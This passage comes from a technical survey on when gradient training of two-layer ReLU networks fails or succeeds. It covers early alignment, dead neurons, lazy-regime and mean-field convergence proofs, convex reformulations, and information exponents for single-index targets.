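The result may not hold if the set-up changes slightly. If we raise all the labels by Δ, the best intercepts are no longer zero, and the network learns them slowly enough for the bends to keep moving. In the experiments, this changed the trend once the width was well above 1/|Δ|, but narrower networks still mostly got stuck. Random starting biases scatter the bends over the data, and a wide enough network can then fit the examples without moving the bends. Holzmüller and Steinwart leave open whether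 such a network predicts new data well. Holzmüller also found that rescaling the starting weights makes the failure unlikely.

### Early alignment

In that example the weights barely move, as in the lazy regime. With much smaller starting weights, the neurons can change direction a lot, and training can fail for a different reason. Etienne Boursier and Nicolas Flammarion analysed this case in *Early alignment in two-layer networks training is a two-edged sword*, using gradient flow and starting weights of size λ/√m for a small λ.

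While the weights are tiny, the network outputs almost zero, so the residual on each example is nearly equal to its label. A neuron with a positive output weight then turns towards a local maximum of

y₁ReLU(v·x₁) + … + yₙReLU(v·xₙ)

over directions v of length 1, where each xₖ includes a constant coordinate for the bias. (With a negative output weight, it turns towards a local minimum.) The greedy method that adds one neuron at a time looks for the best direction overall by nearly the same measure. Here each neuron only climbs locally from its own random start.

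Most neurons turn in a time that does not depend on λ, but growing to ordinary size takes a time proportional to ln(1/λ), so the directions settle first if λ is small enough. Boursier and Flammarion proved that, while the weights are still tiny, nearly all neurons either point in one of a few directions or are off at every example. Their theorem assumes that the sum above has no saddle points, which is always true for data with two coordinates. Maennel and co-workers had described this early alignment heuristically in 2018.

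The failure with three data points follows from it. Take the inputs −0.9, 0 and 0.9 with labels 1, 0.1 and 1, which meet the conditions of the theorem. Two neurons fit them exactly:

f(x) = ReLU(19x/18 + 0.05) + ReLU(−19x/18 + 0.05).

But the sum above has only one local maximum, the direction with hidden weight 0 and a positive bias. Every neuron with a positive output weight either turns to that direction, where its output is the same for every input, or is off at all three points and never moves. The aligned neurons then grow until the network outputs 0.7 everywhere. This is the best straight-line fit, with a mean squared error of 0.18.

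At this point the output is 0.3 too low at the two outer inputs and 0.6 too high at the middle one. A neuron with a positive output weight that is active at only one outer input would reduce the loss, but no such neuron remains after alignment. A neuron with a negative output weight could lower the output at the middle input, but it would also lower it at one or both outer inputs, and the net effect never reduces the loss.

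Extra width doesn't help, because the additional neurons turn to the same direction and the threshold for λ depends on the data, not the width. The result is consistent with the theorems that infinitely wide networks reach the global minimum, because those theorems require neurons pointing in every direction throughout training, and their proofs guarantee this only for smooth activations or infinitely many examples.

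The result also depends on the balance between the two layers. Under gradient flow, aⱼ² − |wⱼ|² stays constant for every neuron, so a neuron that starts with |aⱼ| ≥ |wⱼ| cannot change the sign of its output weight. If some neurons start with |aⱼ| < |wⱼ|, their output weights can change sign during alignment, and training then reaches zero loss on these three points. With the leaky ReLU, a wide enough network also fits the three points, because some neurons turn too slowly to align. Large starting weights also avoid the poor solution, but they lead to the lazy regime.

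Boursier and Flammarion expect the first two changes to fail on some other datasets. In one experiment without the balance condition, training ended at a network equivalent to one with five neurons, although the data needed eight.

A follow-up paper, *Simplicity bias and optimization threshold in two-layer ReLU networks*, studies labels that come from a linear model with Gaussian inputs. With many training examples, only two alignment directions remain, and a network that does not fit the training data perfectly can still predict new data well.

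### Neurons that are off from the start

A neuron that is off at every possible input has zero gradient, so no gradient method ever changes its weights. Jentzen and Riekert (2024), in *Non-convergence to global minimizers for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization*, used this fact to prove that training misses the global minimum with probability tending to 1 as the width grows. The theorem covers SGD, Adam (which adapts the step size for each weight), and several related methods.

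Lₘ denotes the lowest population loss at width m. If the target is continuous and no network of any width represents it exactly, then Lₘ < Lₘ₋₁. A network of width m − 1 can compute any function that a width-m network with a dead neuron computes, so the loss of a network with a dead neuron is at least Lₘ₋₁. If each neuron starts dead with probability p, gradient descent reaches Lₘ with probability at most e^(−pm).

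For a network with one input between 0 and 1, a hidden neuron with weight w and bias b is dead if both b and w + b are negative. This has probability 3/8 when w and b are drawn from the same normal distribution with mean zero. At width 20, the probability of reaching the minimum is then below 0.1%. With ten inputs, each between −1 and 1, the probability that a neuron is dead is below 0.000014, so the bound on the probability of reaching the minimum is weak until the network has more than 70,000 neurons.

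The theorem guarantees only a small gap, the difference between Lₘ₋₁ and Lₘ. For x² on [0, 1], the best network of width m has a mean squared error of about 1/(180m⁴), or 6 × 10⁻¹¹ at width 100. At that width, one dead neuron raises the lowest achievable error by about 4%. If three-eighths of the neurons are dead, the lowest achievable error is 6.6 times as large, which is still below 10⁻⁹.

The theorem gives no upper limit on the loss, so a run may also end with a much higher loss. Jentzen and Riekert stress that their result does not rule out good local minima, whose loss approaches the optimum as the width grows. Other researchers have proved that training finds such minima in simplified cases, such as networks with one input where only the biases are trained.

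Bad local minima exist as well. Adding m − k dead neurons to the best network of width k gives a local minimum at width m with loss L_k, because small changes to the weights leave the new neurons off. The losses of these minima range from the error of the best constant down to L_m. The proof does not give the probability that training ends at any of them.

Two later papers extend the argument to deep networks, where an entire layer can be dead. In *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (2024), the probability of reaching a nonzero global minimum is at most

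(1 − q^(l(l+1)))^(L−1)

for L hidden layers of at most l neurons each, where q is the probability that a starting weight is negative. With q = ½ and three neurons per layer, the bound falls to about a third only at roughly 4,000 layers. *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (2025) proves that the probability of missing the optimum tends to 1, again if the depth grows fast enough relative to the width.

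The argument fails when a narrower network can already reach the lowest loss, since a few dead neurons then do no harm. This happens when a network has far more neurons than it needs to fit its training set. The argument also fails for the leaky ReLU, whose slope is never zero. If the biases start at zero and the inputs include both positive and negative values, no neuron starts dead, but all the bends start at zero, as in Holzmüller and Steinwart's example.

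### Training that takes too long

Even when the loss tends to its lowest value, it can do so too slowly to be useful. Wojtowytsch and E (2020) proved this in *Can Shallow Neural Networks Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?* for gradient flow on networks in the mean-field scaling, where the output is the average of the neurons' outputs.

In gradient flow, the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared speed of the weights, suitably averaged over the neurons. Since the loss cannot fall below zero, the weights move at most √(L₀t) in time t, where L₀ is the starting loss. The Barron norm, which measures a network's total weight, is at most proportional to the squared size of the weights, so it grows at most linearly with t.

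When inputs are spread evenly over the unit cube in d dimensions, networks with a Barron norm of at most B cannot, in general, get the squared error much below B^(−4/(d−2)) on some targets that never change faster than 1 per unit of distance. The population loss on these targets therefore cannot keep falling faster than about t^(−4/(d−2)), where t is training time. At this rate, halving the loss multiplies the training time by 32 when d = 22 and by about 34 million when d = 102.

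The bound holds at every width and for any number of training examples. But it applies only to targets with an infinite Barron norm, and two-layer networks have no dimension-free guarantee of approximating those well.

Wojtowytsch and E trained networks of 1,500 neurons on 20,000 examples. When the target was a Barron function, the loss fell at almost the same rate in every dimension, roughly like t^(−1.5) or faster, where t is training time. For a target with an infinite Barron norm, the loss fell more slowly as the number of inputs grew. With only 4,000 examples and 250 inputs, the training loss for the second target fell quickly, but the population loss rose because of estimation error.

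Training is nevertheless slow for some Barron functions. Wu (2021), in *Training neural networks*, a set of lecture slides, points out that every parity on d bits has a Barron norm of at most a constant times d². The weak gradient that parity produces also lets Wu bound how far gradient flow can move the weights. Averaged over all parities, the distance from the starting weights at time t is at most of order

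e^(Kt/2^(d/2)) − 1

for a constant K. With 100 bits, the weights hardly move until t is around 10¹⁵. The proof uses the hinge loss and a model whose output stays between −1 and 1 and whose gradient changes smoothly with the weights, which is not strictly true of a ReLU network. Like the bound on the gradient, it is weak for parities on only a few positions.

A Barron norm that grows only polynomially with d therefore does not guarantee fast training. The Barron function that networks learned quickly in the experiments of Wojtowytsch and E has a norm proportional to √d, but a parity with a norm of order d² can take exponentially long to learn. Wu concludes that the class of Barron functions is probably too large for studying how two-layer networks train.

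## Proofs that gradient training succeeds when the network is wide

Gradient descent reaches zero training loss if the network is wide enough, its weights start at ordinary size and no two training inputs are parallel. Du, Zhai and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, proved this for the network

f(x) = (1/√m)·[a₁ReLU(w₁·x) + … + aₘReLU(wₘ·x)].

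Each aⱼ is set to +1 or −1 at random and stays fixed. The hidden weights start from a standard normal distribution, and gradient descent trains them on the squared loss, summed over n examples whose inputs have length 1. The labels only have to be bounded, so they can be pure noise.

### The kernel matrix

The proof follows the network's outputs on the training examples instead of its weights. Let rᵢ = yᵢ − f(xᵢ) be the residual on example i. Under gradient flow, the velocity of the weight vector wⱼ is aⱼ/√m times the sum of rₖxₖ over the examples k at which neuron j is on. That movement changes the output at xᵢ only if neuron j is on at xᵢ too. Adding up the neurons gives

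rate of change of f(xᵢ) = Hᵢ₁r₁ + Hᵢ₂r₂ + … + Hᵢₙrₙ,

where Hᵢₖ is xᵢ·xₖ times the share of neurons that are on at both xᵢ and xₖ. If the angle between the two inputs is θ, a random neuron is on at both with probability (π − θ)/2π. For a very wide network at the start of training, H is therefore close to the matrix H∞ with entries

cos θ · (π − θ)/2π.

In 2018 Arthur Jacot and co-workers named this kind of function of two inputs the neural tangent kernel.

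If H stayed constant, the residuals would shrink exponentially, each eigenvector's component at a rate equal to its eigenvalue. For two inputs at an angle of 60 degrees, H∞ has ½ on the diagonal and 1/6 off it, so its eigenvalues are 2/3 and 1/3. Equal residuals then shrink like e^(−2t/3) and opposite ones like e^(−t/3). In general, the slowest rate is the smallest eigenvalue, λ₀, which Du and colleagues proved is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel. Biases with random starting values add a constant coordinate to every input, so distinct inputs are never parallel. *Convergence rates for gradient descent* (2021) proves that λ₀ is also positive for distinct inputs and any piecewise-linear activation with at least one bend.

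In the two-point example, with inputs +1 and −1, H is diagonal, and its diagonal entries are proportional to the shares of neurons with positive and negative weights. One of these entries is zero exactly when all the weights start with the same sign, and those are the runs that fail.

### Why the matrix hardly changes

H depends on which neurons are on at which examples, and training can change that. The proof has to show that it changes little, and it does so with a loop. Suppose the smallest eigenvalue of H has stayed above λ₀/2 so far. Then:

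- The sum of squared residuals has shrunk at least as fast as e^(−λ₀t).
- Each weight vector's speed is at most √n/√m times the length of the residual vector, which starts at around √n. The total distance it travels is therefore at most of order R = n/(λ₀√m).
- A neuron can switch on or off at xᵢ only if wⱼ·xᵢ started within R of zero, which has probability at most 0.8R. Adding up all n² entries, H changes by at most about n²R.

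The smallest eigenvalue stays above λ₀/2 as long as n²R is well below λ₀, which requires m to be well above n⁶/λ₀⁴. At such widths the weights never move far enough to break the assumption. The full condition on m also includes a factor of 1/δ³, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. Gradient descent with a step size η of about λ₀/n² multiplies the squared error by at most 1 − ηλ₀/2 at each step. Under gradient flow, the result also holds when the output weights are trained, but the required width grows by a logarithmic factor.

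Du and colleagues also trained networks on 1,000 random points with random labels. Wider networks converged faster, fewer of their neurons switched, and their weights moved less.

In the lazy regime, the network behaves like a linear model whose features, the functions x·1{wⱼ(0)·x ≥ 0}, are fixed by the random initialization.

### How wide the proofs need the network to be

For 1,000 examples, n⁶ is 10¹⁸. The factor 1/λ₀⁴ can also be large. It is 16 for two perpendicular inputs, where λ₀ is ½, but about 10¹⁰ for two inputs one degree apart, where λ₀ is about 0.003.

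Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, removed most of the dependence on n for classification, with labels of 1 and −1 and the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−y·f(x))). Instead of λ₀ they use a margin γ, which measures how clearly the features of an infinitely wide network separate the two classes. Their theorem needs a width of

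65,536 · (√(2 ln(4n/δ)) + ln(4/ε))² / γ⁸

for a training loss of ε, averaged over the steps. For inputs of length 1 the margin cannot exceed ½. Even at γ = ½, with ε = δ = 0.01 and a million examples, the formula gives 2.5 billion neurons. But a million times as many examples raises that only to 3.4 billion.

For random labels, the margin γ can be as small as about 1/√n, which turns 1/γ⁸ into n⁴, so fitting noise again requires a width polynomial in n. For labels with a simple structure, such as a noisy XOR of two inputs, the margin shrinks only like 1/ln n. Ji and Telgarsky show that a proof that begins by separating the data with the starting features cannot avoid some polynomial dependence on 1/γ. They also show that if the margin holds for the whole distribution, about 1/ε² examples and 1/ε steps are enough to misclassify at most a fraction ε of new data, up to logarithmic factors.

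### What fixed features cannot learn

A network that stays in the lazy regime can learn only what a linear model on its random features can learn. Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, proved that this excludes an accurate fit to some single ReLU neurons. The inputs are Gaussian and the target is ReLU(w·x + b), with w of length d³. Take any N features drawn without knowledge of the target, and combine them with coefficients u₁, …, u_N. If the squared error is at most 1/50, then

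N × (largest |uᵢ|) ≥ e^(cd)/(200d⁴)

for some constant c > 0, so either the number of features or the coefficients must be exponentially large in d.

The proof adds 6d² + 1 ReLUs along one direction to make a zigzag. Zigzags along random directions are nearly uncorrelated with any fixed function, as parities are. A moderate combination of fixed features therefore can't match the zigzag, so at least one of the ReLUs in the sum can't be matched this way either.

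An error of 1/50 is a strict standard for a neuron whose input w·x is typically of size d³, so the theorem does not rule out a rough fit. Yehudai and Shamir also proved that SGD on wide two-layer networks with smooth activations learns low-degree polynomials, though the width in their bound exceeds 10⁹⁹ for degree 2 and ten inputs. But gradient methods also learn single ReLU neurons from Gaussian inputs, at least when the neuron has no bias, and random features can't explain this.

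Ganguli and Constantinescu (2026), in *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning*, analyzed how the fixed features limit learning when the inputs lie on a circle. The kernel's eigenvalue for a wave with k cycles shrinks like 1/k², so the lazy network fits fast oscillations slowly and needs on the order of k² examples to learn them. Their main example is a sawtooth made by composing a tent-shaped function with itself. With L layers it has 2^(L−1) peaks, and kernel regression needs on the order of 4^L examples to learn it, while the best possible method needs at most about L⁴. At L = 12, ignoring constants, that is 17 million examples versus 21,000.

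Ordinary training does not necessarily reach the lower figure. For L of about 5 or more, every network they trained on the sawtooth stalled at the error of a constant prediction, although a network of width 2 and depth L can represent it exactly. They therefore measured the gap on the parity of four hidden positions among 30 bits, using 10,000 examples. The kernel, taken from a four-layer network, had a test error of 1.01, where 1 is chance. A two-layer ReLU network of width 512, trained with Adam, reached 3.2 × 10⁻⁷. The kernel would need an estimated 30⁴, or 810,000, examples for this task.

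On smooth targets (cosines with few cycles), the kernel did about as well as the network when there were few examples. With 5,000 examples the kernel did better, with an error of about 10⁻¹¹ against about 10⁻⁷ for the network. How much accuracy is lost in the lazy regime therefore depends on the target.

### A network as a distribution of neurons

If the network's output is the average of its m neurons' outputs, each neuron contributes on the order of 1/m instead of 1/√m, and the features keep changing during training at any width. The order of the neurons doesn't matter, so the distribution μ of their weights (a, w) determines the network. In the mean-field limit, m goes to infinity and μ can be a continuous distribution.

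The output f is linear in μ, because mixing two distributions half and half averages the two functions. The squared loss is convex in f, so it is also convex in μ. In the two-point example, the loss was not convex in the weights, because averaging (1, −1) and (−1, 1) gave the useless network (0, 0). Both settings correspond to the same distribution, with half the neurons at 1 and half at −1, so mixing them gives that distribution again.

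Convexity in μ doesn't guarantee that gradient descent reaches the minimum, because gradient descent cannot move along the straight line from one distribution to another. Doing so would require deleting neurons in one place and creating them in another, and training can only move neurons continuously. Let g(u) again be the slope of the loss when a tiny new neuron in direction u starts to grow. Training is stationary if the loss has no slope at the existing neurons, but the loss is minimal only if g is also nonnegative everywhere. (For a neuron with a negative output weight, the sign of g flips.) At a spurious stationary point, adding a neuron in some direction would lower the loss, but no existing neuron points in that direction.

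*On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models* (Chizat and Bach, 2018) rules this out by starting with neurons in every direction, such as over a whole sphere around the origin. The exact condition is that every path from a small sphere to a larger one must meet the starting distribution. Under the paper's assumptions, the neurons move as a continuous flow, which can't tear a hole in such a surface, so some neuron always points in any direction with negative g. Multiplying all of a ReLU neuron's weights by c multiplies its output by c², so that neuron grows at a rate proportional to its size, and therefore exponentially. Training therefore can't settle at a spurious point.

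Their theorem shows that if the flow converges, its limit is a global minimum, and the loss of finite networks tends to the same value as width and time both go to infinity. They could not prove that the flow converges. The kink of the ReLU breaks the argument, so the theorem covers a variant with fixed output signs in which each weight θ enters as θ|θ|. It gives no convergence rate and no bound on the width needed. In an experiment with ordinary ReLU neurons and a teacher network of four neurons, training failed with 5 student neurons and succeeded with 10 and with 100. When they fixed the neurons' positions on a grid and trained only the output weights, which is a convex problem, they needed far more neurons.

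In the same year, Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved that SGD follows a partial differential equation for μ in a suitable scaling limit, and proved a general convergence result for noisy SGD. Noisy SGD adds Gaussian noise to every update, which keeps moving the neurons in all directions, so the starting distribution matters less. The noise also spreads out the final distribution, so training ends near the lowest loss but not at it.

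### Finite width and finite time

The distribution of a network with m neurons initially deviates from the infinite-width limit by about 1/√m. The simplest bounds allow this deviation to grow exponentially with training time, so they are useful only up to times of order ln m. Better bounds on the deviation are called propagation of chaos, where "chaos" means that the neurons become nearly independent.

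*Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) reviews the state of the field as of October 2026. Without noise, the general theorems still hold only for infinite width and infinite time, and results under realistic assumptions are largely open. Glasgow and Bruna have bounded the gap between finite and infinitely wide networks uniformly over all times, but they assume that the loss of the infinitely wide network converges, which Chizat and Bach could not prove either.

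Much more is known when training includes noise. Several groups have proved that both the infinite-width limit and networks of finite width converge at an exponential rate. Most of these proofs depend on a log-Sobolev inequality, which measures how quickly the noise spreads the neurons out. An accurate result needs weak noise, but the inequality's constant can become exponentially small as the noise gets weaker, so training may still take a long time despite the exponential rate.

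### Training as a convex problem

In *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers* (2020), Mert Pilanci and Tolga Ergen avoided gradient descent on the weights. They turned the problem of minimizing the squared training loss plus weight decay, a penalty of (β/2)(|wⱼ|² + aⱼ²) for each neuron, into an equivalent convex problem.

Multiplying wⱼ by a positive number and dividing aⱼ by it leaves the network unchanged. The penalty is smallest when |wⱼ| = |aⱼ|, where it equals β|aⱼ||wⱼ|. So we can write each neuron as ±ReLU(v·x) for a single vector v, with penalty β|v|. If the neuron's on–off pattern on the n examples is fixed, its output on each example is either v·xᵢ or 0, which is linear in v, and the vectors with that pattern are the solutions of n linear inequalities. If two neurons have the same pattern and the same output sign, we can replace them with one neuron with vector v + v′. This leaves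 the network's outputs on the examples unchanged and doesn't increase the penalty, because |v + v′| is at most |v| + |v′|.

One neuron per pattern and sign is therefore enough. Training becomes the convex problem of choosing one vector for each pattern and sign, subject to linear inequalities, to minimise a squared error plus β times the sum of the vectors' lengths.

In the two-point example there are only two useful patterns, on at +1 or on at −1. Let p and q be the lengths of the two vectors with positive output sign. The problem is to minimise

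½[(p − 1)² + (q − 1)²] + β(p + q),

and the solution is p = q = 1 − β. The trap with both neurons on the same side has disappeared, because both patterns are present from the beginning.

The number of patterns makes the convex problem hard to solve, and it also limits the enumeration algorithm of Arora and co-workers. With 100 examples, two inputs and biases (treated as weights on a constant input), the convex problem has up to about 59,000 variables and two million inequalities. Its size is polynomial in the number of examples n when the number of inputs d is fixed, but exponential in d. The exponent of n does not depend on the width m, unlike in the enumeration algorithm.

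That does not contradict the NP-hardness theorems, because the convex problem gives the best network only if the network is allowed as many neurons as the solution uses. The solution never needs more neurons than there are examples. If it has more, we can rescale them until one vanishes, without changing the fit or raising the penalty. With their levee data, Froese and Hertrich ask about networks with far fewer neurons than examples, so a solution with more neurons does not answer their question. The convex problem also grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and Bach's NP-hard search for the best next neuron is a search over the same patterns.

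The equivalence identifies the lowest penalised loss but does not show that gradient descent on the original weights reaches it. *Implicit Convex Regularizers of CNN Architectures* (2020) derives similar convex problems for two- and three-layer convolutional networks.

### Approximation rates that training reaches

The lazy proofs fit a finite sample exactly, whereas approximation theory measures the error over a whole region. Gentile and Welper (2022), in *Approximation results for Gradient Descent trained Shallow Neural Networks in 1d*, combined the two for networks of the form

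f(x) = (1/√m)·[a₁ReLU(x − θ₁) + … + aₘReLU(x − θₘ)]

with one input between −1 and 1. The signs aⱼ are random and fixed, and gradient flow moves only the bends θⱼ, which start at random positions. The loss is the squared error over the whole interval, as if there were infinitely many examples.

The kernel then has infinitely many eigenvalues, which tend to zero, so no positive λ₀ exists. Gentile and Welper use the smoothness of the target instead. If the initial residual is smooth, it remains about as smooth during training. A smooth residual contains little of the fast waves, which training removes slowly.

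For smoothness s between 0 and ½ (roughly, the number of derivatives that the target has), the final error is at most a constant times m^(−p), with

p = s(1 − s) / (4(2 − s)).

As s approaches ½, p approaches 1/24, and the error of a broken line with m evenly spaced bends, m^(−s), approaches m^(−1/2). Halving the error bound then takes about four times as many pieces for the broken line, but about 2²⁴ (17 million) times as many neurons for the trained network. The output weights are fixed, so a steep slope needs several neurons with nearby bends, and the bends stay too close to their random starting positions to gather where the target curves most. In experiments, the trained networks did better than the bound but worse than the best possible rate.

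Welper (2024), in *Approximation and Gradient Descent Training with Neural Networks*, obtained the same rate for gradient descent with finite steps. Welper (2023), in *Approximation Results for Gradient Descent trained Neural Networks*, covered deep networks with several inputs, again at a lower rate than classical methods achieve. That proof needs smooth activations, and it assumes a lower bound on the kernel's eigenvalues that is proved for ReLU but only tested numerically for smooth activations.

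### Two neurons and a linear target

Proofs without great width exist for simple targets. Tinaz, Xie and Soltanolkotabi (2026), in *When Both Layers Learn*, trained both layers of the network

f(x) = v₁ReLU(w₁·x) − v₂ReLU(w₂·x)

on the linear target a·x, with Gaussian inputs. Since z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z), the network is exact when v₁w₁ = a and v₂w₂ = −a.

There is also an infinite family of bad stationary points, with v₁w₁ = (c + 1)a and v₂w₂ = ca for any c > 0 or c < −1. For positive c, both neurons are on when a·x is positive, and their outputs combine to the correct value. When a·x is negative, both are off and the output is 0, so the network misses half of the target's variance. This is a many-dimensional version of the trap in the two-point example. The loss is flat along the family and does not curve downward in any direction there, so standard arguments about escaping from saddle points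 do not apply.

Tinaz and colleagues proved that gradient descent from small random weights avoids the trap. The hidden weights first turn towards a and −a, both layers then grow, and finally the error shrinks geometrically. The result requires only that the number of examples exceed a constant times the number of inputs d, and its failure probability is exponentially small in d. The first two phases take a number of steps proportional to log(1/σ), where σ is the starting scale.

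The theorem assumes that the two output weights start with opposite signs. In the paper's experiments with random signs, runs got stuck only when the signs were equal, which happens half the time. With k neurons, all the signs agree with probability 2^(1−k), which is also the failure rate in the two-point example. In high dimension a neuron can turn, so its starting direction hardly matters compared with its output sign. For wider networks the paper has only experiments. In these, the neurons with positive output weights and those with negative output weights each add up to the right vector, though individual neurons no longer align with a or −a.

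### How the successes and failures fit together

The theorems about success and failure assume different starting weights, widths, data and training times. In the table, "starting size" is the typical output of one neuron before training.

| Result | Starting size | Width | Data | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | 1/√m | above n⁶/λ₀⁴ | n fixed examples | about ln(1/ε)/λ₀ | zero training loss |
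| Chizat and Bach | 1/m, in all directions | infinite | any, under regularity conditions | infinite | lowest loss, if training converges |
| Tinaz and colleagues | small | 2 | at least Cd Gaussian examples | logarithmic in 1/σ and 1/ε | exact linear target |
| Holzmüller and Steinwart | 1/√m, zero biases | grows, but at most n^(1−ε) | growing sample | any | one straight line on each side of zero |
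| Boursier and Flammarion | λ²/m, tiny λ | any | three points | infinite | best straight line |
| Wojtowytsch and E | 1/m | any | any | t | loss falls very slowly for some targets |

The neurons' starting size determines how far they must move. To change the output by 1, each of the m neurons must change its contribution by about 1/m. For a neuron of size 1/√m, this is a relative change of only 1/√m, so a wide network stays lazy. For a neuron of size 1/m, the relative change is about 1, and the features move substantially. A neuron of size λ²/m must grow by a factor of 1/λ², which leaves time for early alignment.

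A lazy network can fit the three points on which early alignment fails. Their kernel matrix has a smallest eigenvalue of about 0.14, so the theorem of Du and colleagues guarantees that a wide enough network trained from ordinary starting weights fits them perfectly. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2019) restates the theorem for hidden weights of starting size κ. The required width then contains a factor of 1/κ², so smaller starting weights require more neurons. This is because a neuron with smaller weights needs less movement to switch off, which changes the kernel.

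Holzmüller and Steinwart's example has an ordinary starting size, but all its biases start at zero. The features on each side of zero are then just x and a constant, so the kernel matrix for the six points has rank at most 4 and at least two eigenvalues equal to zero. The labels lie entirely in the directions with eigenvalue zero, so a network that follows this kernel never reduces its error on them. Extra width makes the failure more likely because a wider network follows its kernel more closely. Random starting biases make all six eigenvalues positive. The general theorems don't apply to the same networks either, because one requires a width above n⁶, which is 10³⁶ neurons for a million examples, and the other a width below n.

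Dead neurons do no harm in the networks that Du and colleagues study, which are far wider than an exact fit requires. The persistent minima that Zimmermann and colleagues describe require all the neurons to have gathered in a few directions. Chizat and Bach's starting condition prevents this in the cases their theorem covers.

The slow training that Wojtowytsch and E proved is compatible with the mean-field theorem, because the theorem gives no convergence rate and a loss that falls very slowly can still tend to zero.

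Du and colleagues' theorem holds for any labels, including those of a hidden parity, so a wide enough lazy network fits 10,000 parity examples perfectly. In Ganguli and Constantinescu's experiment, however, the corresponding kernel predicted new examples no better than chance. The optimisation error is zero in this case, and the remaining error is estimation error, which takes hundreds of thousands of examples to remove for this target and these fixed features.

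## How the target function sets the cost of training

Even when a network can fit its training set exactly, some functions take far more examples to learn than others. To study why, theorists usually fix Gaussian inputs and let the label depend on only a few directions. In a single-index model there is one hidden direction u, a vector of length 1, and the label is

y = g(u·x),

where g is a function of one variable, the link function. In a multi-index model the label depends on the projections of x on a few hidden directions, as it does for a narrow teacher network.

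These targets are easy to approximate. If all the neurons of a two-layer network point along u, the number needed depends only on g, not on the number of inputs d. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) proves that a brute-force search through all directions finds u from only about d examples. Gradient training has to find u without such a search, and the data and computation it needs depend strongly on g.

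### The information exponent

The Hermite polynomials h₀, h₁, h₂, … play the role for a normal variable z that parities play for bit strings. They have mean square 1 and are uncorrelated with each other. After the constant h₀ = 1, the first ones are

h₁ = z, h₂ = (z² − 1)/√2, h₃ = (z³ − 3z)/√6.

The link function is a weighted sum of the functions hⱼ, g = c₀ + c₁h₁ + c₂h₂ + …, where the weight cⱼ is the average of g(z)hⱼ(z).

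Let a student neuron σ(w·x) have a weight vector w of length 1, and let m = w·u be its overlap with the hidden direction. The average of hⱼ(u·x)hⱼ(w·x) is mʲ, and the average is zero if the two degrees differ. If σ has Hermite coefficients sⱼ, the neuron's average product with the label is therefore

c₀s₀ + c₁s₁m + c₂s₂m² + c₃s₃m³ + …,

and the population loss depends on u only through this sum. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, defined the information exponent k, which here is the smallest j ≥ 1 with cⱼ ≠ 0. (The neuron's own coefficient sₖ must also be nonzero.) When m is small, the first surviving term dominates, and its slope with respect to m is proportional to m^(k−1).

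A random direction in d dimensions has an overlap of about 1/√d with u, so the signal at the start of training has size about d^(−(k−1)/2). For d = 1,000, this is of order 1 for k = 1, about 0.03 for k = 2, 0.001 for k = 3 and 0.00003 for k = 4.

A single ReLU neuron has information exponent 1, while |z| and z² have exponent 2. The function z³ − 3z has exponent 3, but z³ has exponent 1 because its Hermite expansion, (z³ − 3z) + 3z, includes a linear term. A network can approximate z³ and z³ − 3z about equally well.

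### From a weak signal to a number of examples

One-pass SGD uses each example once. Suppose that each step has size η. On average a step raises m by about η·m^(k−1), and the randomness of the single example adds a change of about η in either direction. Starting from m₀, the signal needs

T = m₀ / (η·m₀^(k−1))

steps to double m. The random changes add up to about η√T over that time, and this must stay below m₀ or it will drown the signal. Together the two conditions give

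T ≥ 1/m₀^(2(k−1)) = d^(k−1).

For d = 1,000 and k = 3, m₀ is about 0.03, so η can be at most about 0.00003 and the first doubling takes about a million examples. The second doubling takes half as long because the signal has grown. For k = 2, every doubling takes the same time, which adds a factor of log d. For k = 1, noise in the other d − 1 directions sets the limit, and averaging it out takes about d examples.

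Ben Arous and colleagues proved these rates for a single neuron of fixed length: about d examples for k = 1, d log d for k = 2 and d^(k−1) for k ≥ 3. The rates are sufficient and necessary, up to logarithmic factors. When k is odd, the neuron must start with a positive overlap, since a negative one shrinks towards zero. In a wide network, about half of the neurons start with a positive overlap.

Once m is no longer small, training needs only about d more examples. In one experiment with d = 3,000, Ben Arous and colleagues ran SGD on 90 million examples of the target z³ − 3z, and almost all of them were needed to move m away from 0. Runs that started at m = 0.5 converged rapidly with 1.5 million examples.

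*Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) proves that the lower bound holds for ordinary SGD on two-layer networks. The proof doesn't require fixed-length weights or tiny steps, but it assumes the loss −y·f(x) and a bounded target. As long as the hidden weights are nearly perpendicular to u, the gradient is almost all noise, and the weights move almost as in a random walk. A random walk in d dimensions has no preferred direction, so the overlap stays around 1/√d.

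The theorem holds when the width is any fixed power of the input dimension d, so extra neurons don't remove the difficulty of training. Even the best of a thousand random neurons starts with only about three times the typical overlap with the target direction.

The information exponent describes a link function that stays fixed as d grows, and it can be a misleading guide to training time when the link function changes with d. The target sin(r·(u·x)) has exponent 1 for every r, but its first Hermite coefficient is r·e^(−r²/2), which is about 2 × 10⁻²¹ for r = 10. Barzilai and Shamir proved that with r = √d, the loss of a two-layer network barely changes for at least e^(d^(1/3)) training steps.

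### Transforming the labels

Using the same labels differently can make the problem much easier. The function z³ − 3z rises to 2 at z = −1, falls to −2 at z = 1 and exceeds 2 only when z > 2. A label above 2 therefore means that u·x is above 2, and by symmetry a label below −2 means that u·x is below −2. A learner can keep only these examples, flip the sign of the inputs with negative labels, and average them. With d = 1,000 and 10,000 examples, about 455 remain. Their average has a component of about 2.4 along u and a random part of length about 1.5, so after rescaling to length 1 its overlap with u is about 0.85. One-pass SGD needs about a million examples to start learning the same target.

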